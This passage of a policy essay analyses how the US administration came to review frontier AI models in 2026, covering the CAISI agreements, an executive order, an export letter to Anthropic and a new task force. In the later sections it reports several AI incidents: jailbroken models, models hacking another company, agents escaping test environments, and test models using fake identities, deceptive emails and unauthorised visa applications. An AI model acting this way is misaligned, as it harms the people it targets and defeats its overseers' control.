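Some testing had gone on throughout. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May, including some of unreleased models. CAISI is very unlikely to have done all of them in the six weeks after Sacks announced his departure. The interest of cabinet members was new that spring, as was the possibility that a company might suffer if it ignored them.

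Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, dated the change earlier. In an interview on 16 June, he said that for "four months or so" the administration had not had a policy of letting the private sector "rip" (Schneider 2026, *Emergency Pod*). Taken literally, that would put the change in February, when Sacks was still the czar, but McGuire was speaking loosely and also said that the release of Mythos had caused the "sea change". The first clear public sign of a new policy dates from early May.

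### From Mythos to the letter

By then Anthropic had given roughly 50 companies a preview of Mythos and wanted to extend access to 120. Platformer reported that the White House opposed the plan on security grounds. The White House also said it worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers as well, which Anthropic denied. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the model to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft products.

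The agency's interest and the White House's alarm both came from the ability of models to find security flaws in widely used programs. Such a model can help a program's owner fix a flaw or help a criminal exploit it. Defenders therefore benefit a great deal from having the model some weeks before attackers do, and that head start became the main idea behind the new reviews.

The *New York Times*, quoted by Platformer, reported that officials were discussing an order to bring technology executives and officials together to consider ways of overseeing AI, possibly including a formal government review of new models. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from Biden's time, and had renegotiated them to suit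 the Trump administration's priorities. Developers often give CAISI's testers a version of a model with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that the testers can learn what the model can do, including things the safeguards would normally block.

Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June, with a promise that reviews would be voluntary. Within two weeks, that promise looked doubtful. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Schneider called the most powerful model in the world, and by Friday it was offline. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, had apparently told the administration that his company had found jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards). Commerce then sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence to export a particular product.

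The letter is not public, but according to McGuire, it probably restricted foreigners' access to the model, including over the internet. Export law can also treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic would have had to check every Fable 5 user's nationality, and some of its own staff would presumably have lost access to the model they were working on, so the practical answer was to switch it off. The authority behind the letter was old, but Biden's officials had generally exempted emerging technologies from the rule on foreigners in the United States because they worried about the effect on business.

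Lutnick signed the letter. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described the result as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could eventually affect other companies. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order as too burdensome, but his own government had now gone further than that order allowed.

McGuire thought regulation was justified but called this approach reactive and chaotic. He pointed out that Canadians could not use the new American models, while the chips for building such models could still go to China. An official who feared that China might reach AGI first would have wanted the opposite, or at least restrictions on both.

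### How the voluntary review works

The White House set out the procedure in the June order. While a developer is still building a model, it can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials assess the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. The NSA's director then decides whether the model qualifies, after consulting Kratsios, the national cyber director and others. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

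These partners get the model early so that they can repair their own systems. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that might need such help. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate their searches for software flaws and decide which to fix first. The procedure makes good sense as a defence against hackers, but almost nothing in it is designed for AGI.

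The benchmark is the best evidence of what the drafters were worried about. The 2026 order uses cyber ability alone to determine which models are covered frontier models, whereas Biden's testers had also looked at biology and at AI's ability to improve other AI models. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could automate most of AI research would not have to be covered, although anyone expecting a rapid takeoff would find it more alarming than a model that was good only at hacking.

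Officials finished a more detailed framework by the 1 August deadline and were expected to follow the pattern of the evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. They briefed companies on 4 August but did not publish the framework. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. However, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the briefing had accepted the arrangement.

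According to Nolan's sources, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials want to review each model when it is nearly finished. They apparently left out open-weight models, including the strongest Chinese ones, which worry US officials most. A Chinese company would have been unlikely to volunteer anyway.

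During a review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access. This detail fits a concern about AGI better than the others do, because people who fear a rapid takeoff often worry that a company could use a powerful unreleased model to build the next one. Officials may have had that in mind, but more probably they wanted to prevent theft, since the June order calls for protection against "insider-risk" and does not mention AI research.

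It is hard to establish who runs the reviews. The June order gave Commerce only a consulting role, and Nolan heard in August that various officials would conduct them. But in October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that Commerce managed the reviews. Commerce may have ended up with the work because it already had agreements with companies and testers who knew how to do it.

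Models from three companies have been through some form of review. The government took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, worked with the company to strengthen their security, and then let them return. It also worked with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google gave it early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Forlini (2026) describes these cases in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Curi's sources also listed these three companies, but not Microsoft or xAI, which had signed agreements in May.

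The word "voluntary" overstates how much choice the companies had. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* described them as "voluntold". McGuire thought the action against Anthropic had made the system mandatory in practice, and he objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer, who had welcomed the end of Biden's order, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Their complaints were about secrecy and power, and did not depend on AGI being near.

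### The camps inside the administration

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, privately encouraged some oversight, according to Curi. Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing, but Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to him. He had also worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Wiles, a political strategist who had rarely dealt with AI policy day to day, was receptive and helped reopen communication with Anthropic.

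A Treasury secretary can worry about bank security without having a view about AGI, because he would have to deal with a model that could break into payment systems this summer even if AI never improved again. Neither Bessent nor Wiles is known for any statement about when AGI or superintelligence might arrive.

Curi placed Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, on the other side of the argument. They were wary of anything that might slow model development, and of rules that might protect the leading companies from competition. The worry about competition is a version of Sacks's old charge of regulatory capture. Axios reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had helped Sacks and Krishnan press for a federal law to override state AI rules, carried on their work inside the White House after they left.

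Sacks had compared Mythos to a cyber weapon, so opinions on whether it was dangerous did not divide neatly between the two camps. A person can believe AGI is overhyped and still recognize that a particular program is good at breaking into computers.

Officials who agreed about the danger also quarrelled over who should deal with it. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Colleagues had earlier criticised Lutnick for straying off message on television, but he gained influence after signing the letter to Anthropic. A senior official told Axios that Lutnick was "fixing a problem".

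As reported, none of these disputes was about whether AGI was coming. The reports rely on anonymous officials, and those who had spent a year mocking "doomers" had good reason to keep quiet if they now agreed with them. But the cabinet was so divided that an argument about timelines would probably have reached the newspapers, as the arguments about Anthropic, the Treasury and Cairncross did.

### Departures and lost expertise

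Sacks and Krishnan were not the only officials to leave or plan to. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, was preparing to leave in June, which Axios thought would further reduce the administration's technical expertise. Chris Fall, who had recently become director of CAISI when he announced the May agreements, resigned after three months. Schneider also alluded to CAISI losing its top hire because the person's former employer was out of favour.

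The departures seem to reflect disorder more than a new view of AGI. They included Sacks and Krishnan, who had wanted less regulation, as well as Fall, who ran the body that tested models. If the administration had changed its view of AGI, it would probably have protected its few technical staff, because they would be best able to recognise AGI or warn that it was close.

### Why "Super Intelligence" is not a forecast

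Trump signed the order renaming AI on 29 September. It kept the existing legal definition of AI, so it is weak evidence that he now expected superintelligence.

Trump had explained at the United Nations a week earlier that he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake, Stanciuc reported. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, and the order mentions no other consultation. The White House added that the old name implied the tools merely copied human thinking. These reasons concern how impressive AI sounds, and they resemble Trump's complaint about the same word in July 2025, when his advisers were arguing against near-term AGI.

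Someone who expected superintelligence within a few years would have had a reason to reserve the word for machines far more intelligent than people. After the order, an agency that wants to warn the president about such a machine will need a different term.

The definition that Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft for Congress could be more informative. Repeating the existing law would leave the term as a label, while requiring AI to exceed human ability would give it some content but exclude most of what the government now uses it for.

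### The accord and Clayton's task force

Trump paired the order with an accord on AI safety. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed it, promising better internal security, independent safety evaluations and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, it has no penalties or timetable, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them at the event.

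A week earlier Trump had sounded much stricter. "We're going to watch it closely through the Department of Justice," he said. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* contrasted this remark with the accord. Vinh Nguyen, who wrote the piece and was formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expected the companies to set up an organisation to regulate themselves, much as American stockbrokers do. Trump's changes of tone are easier to explain by his audience and his latest agreement than by his expectations about AGI, which he is unlikely to have revised twice in a fortnight.

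In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to continue the work. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson. Kupor runs the government's personnel office, and Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The force has no budget or legal authority of its own. According to Fortune, Trump's list of groups for it to consult included consumers and religious organisations as well as AI companies. Ferguson was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing group METR over AI agents that had escaped their test environments.

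*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started its 120 days. Its deadline is therefore 12 February 2027. The force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science and technology advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biology and other uses with both civilian and military value, and "model control and accountability".

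Sacks, one of the best-known opponents of "doomers", co-chairs the council with Kratsios, so he will help oversee the government's assessment of AI risk. If he still rejects the idea of a rapid takeoff, the section on control will be awkward to write. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, who both signed the accord, are also members of the council.

Control had reached the agenda because models were misbehaving. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed three breaches by its models during testing, and Meta disclosed one. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including the use of fake identities and deceptive emails. Nolan noted that the institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so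 ordinary users would not have seen quite the same behaviour.

The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael took on building a system for companies to report such incidents early. But the White House's account of the meeting included no discussion of new laws or rules.

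This change is bigger than it may look, because in 2025 loss of control was mostly a prediction about future machines. After agents escaped from tests over the summer, officials could worry about control because something had already gone wrong, which was also why they worried about Mythos.

Kupor came closest among the leaders to discussing the pace of progress. He told Curi that it would be a mistake to "assume a static set of knowledge" when writing rules, because legislation might become obsolete immediately. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 could say this, but so could anyone who had watched the industry for a year and wanted to avoid legislating. Kupor also said there was "no daylight" between Trump and his officials on the need to win, but he gave no date for reaching that goal.

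### Why officials changed course

The present danger of hacking best explains the spring reviews. Every step concerned it, from the White House's objection to wider access for Mythos through the June order, and the officials pressing for oversight were responsible for protecting banks and infrastructure. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration defended the order by talking about attacks by adversaries, and promised to deploy "the best and safest tech" rapidly.

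They may also have come to expect AGI a little sooner, since Mythos was better than most people expected at a difficult skill, which is some evidence of rapid progress. Suppose an official had put the chance of AGI within four years at 3 percent, and thought a model like Mythos was three times as likely to appear when it did if AGI was that close as if it was not. Seeing Mythos should then have raised that estimate to between 8 and 9 percent. That is a large change for a sceptic, but it still leaves AGI unlikely. The same official would have gone from seeing the danger to banks as theoretical to seeing it as immediate.

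The numbers are invented, but they show how an official could revise a belief about AGI without that revision causing the policy. They also fit the administration's continued approval of chip sales to China during the summer, because a modest increase in the estimated chance of near-term AGI might not outweigh the commercial and diplomatic reasons for selling.

The quarrel with Anthropic may explain why the June letter was so harsh. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful use". McGuire described "deep personal animosity" between the two sides and wondered whether the government would ever treat OpenAI or Google the same way. But the quarrel can't explain the whole policy, because the government also delayed GPT-5.6, though without taking it away from existing users, and made the May agreements with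 three of Anthropic's competitors. Some agencies were also trying to get more access to Mythos while others were phasing out Anthropic's products.

Public opinion probably mattered more in the autumn than in the spring. In May, Platformer was already describing a backlash against data centres that was putting the administration at odds with its own supporters. However, the framework was secret, so it was probably not meant to calm voters. The accord suits that purpose much better, since it had famous signatories and a ceremony that Trump held five weeks before the congressional elections. Kupor told Curi that the task force had to show Americans that AI was good and that the government took their anxieties seriously.

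The remaining possible explanation is the change of advisers. Reviews might not have returned in the same form if Sacks had still been the czar, because he would have had more chances to object and Bessent would have had less room to act. But Sacks might have objected either because he doubted AGI was near or because he disliked regulation, and he had expressed both views equally often. In practice, he was replaced by a Treasury secretary and a chief of staff with no known opinion about AGI, so the episode can't show which of his views mattered. It does show that the government could return to reviewing models without putting anyone known to expect AGI in charge.
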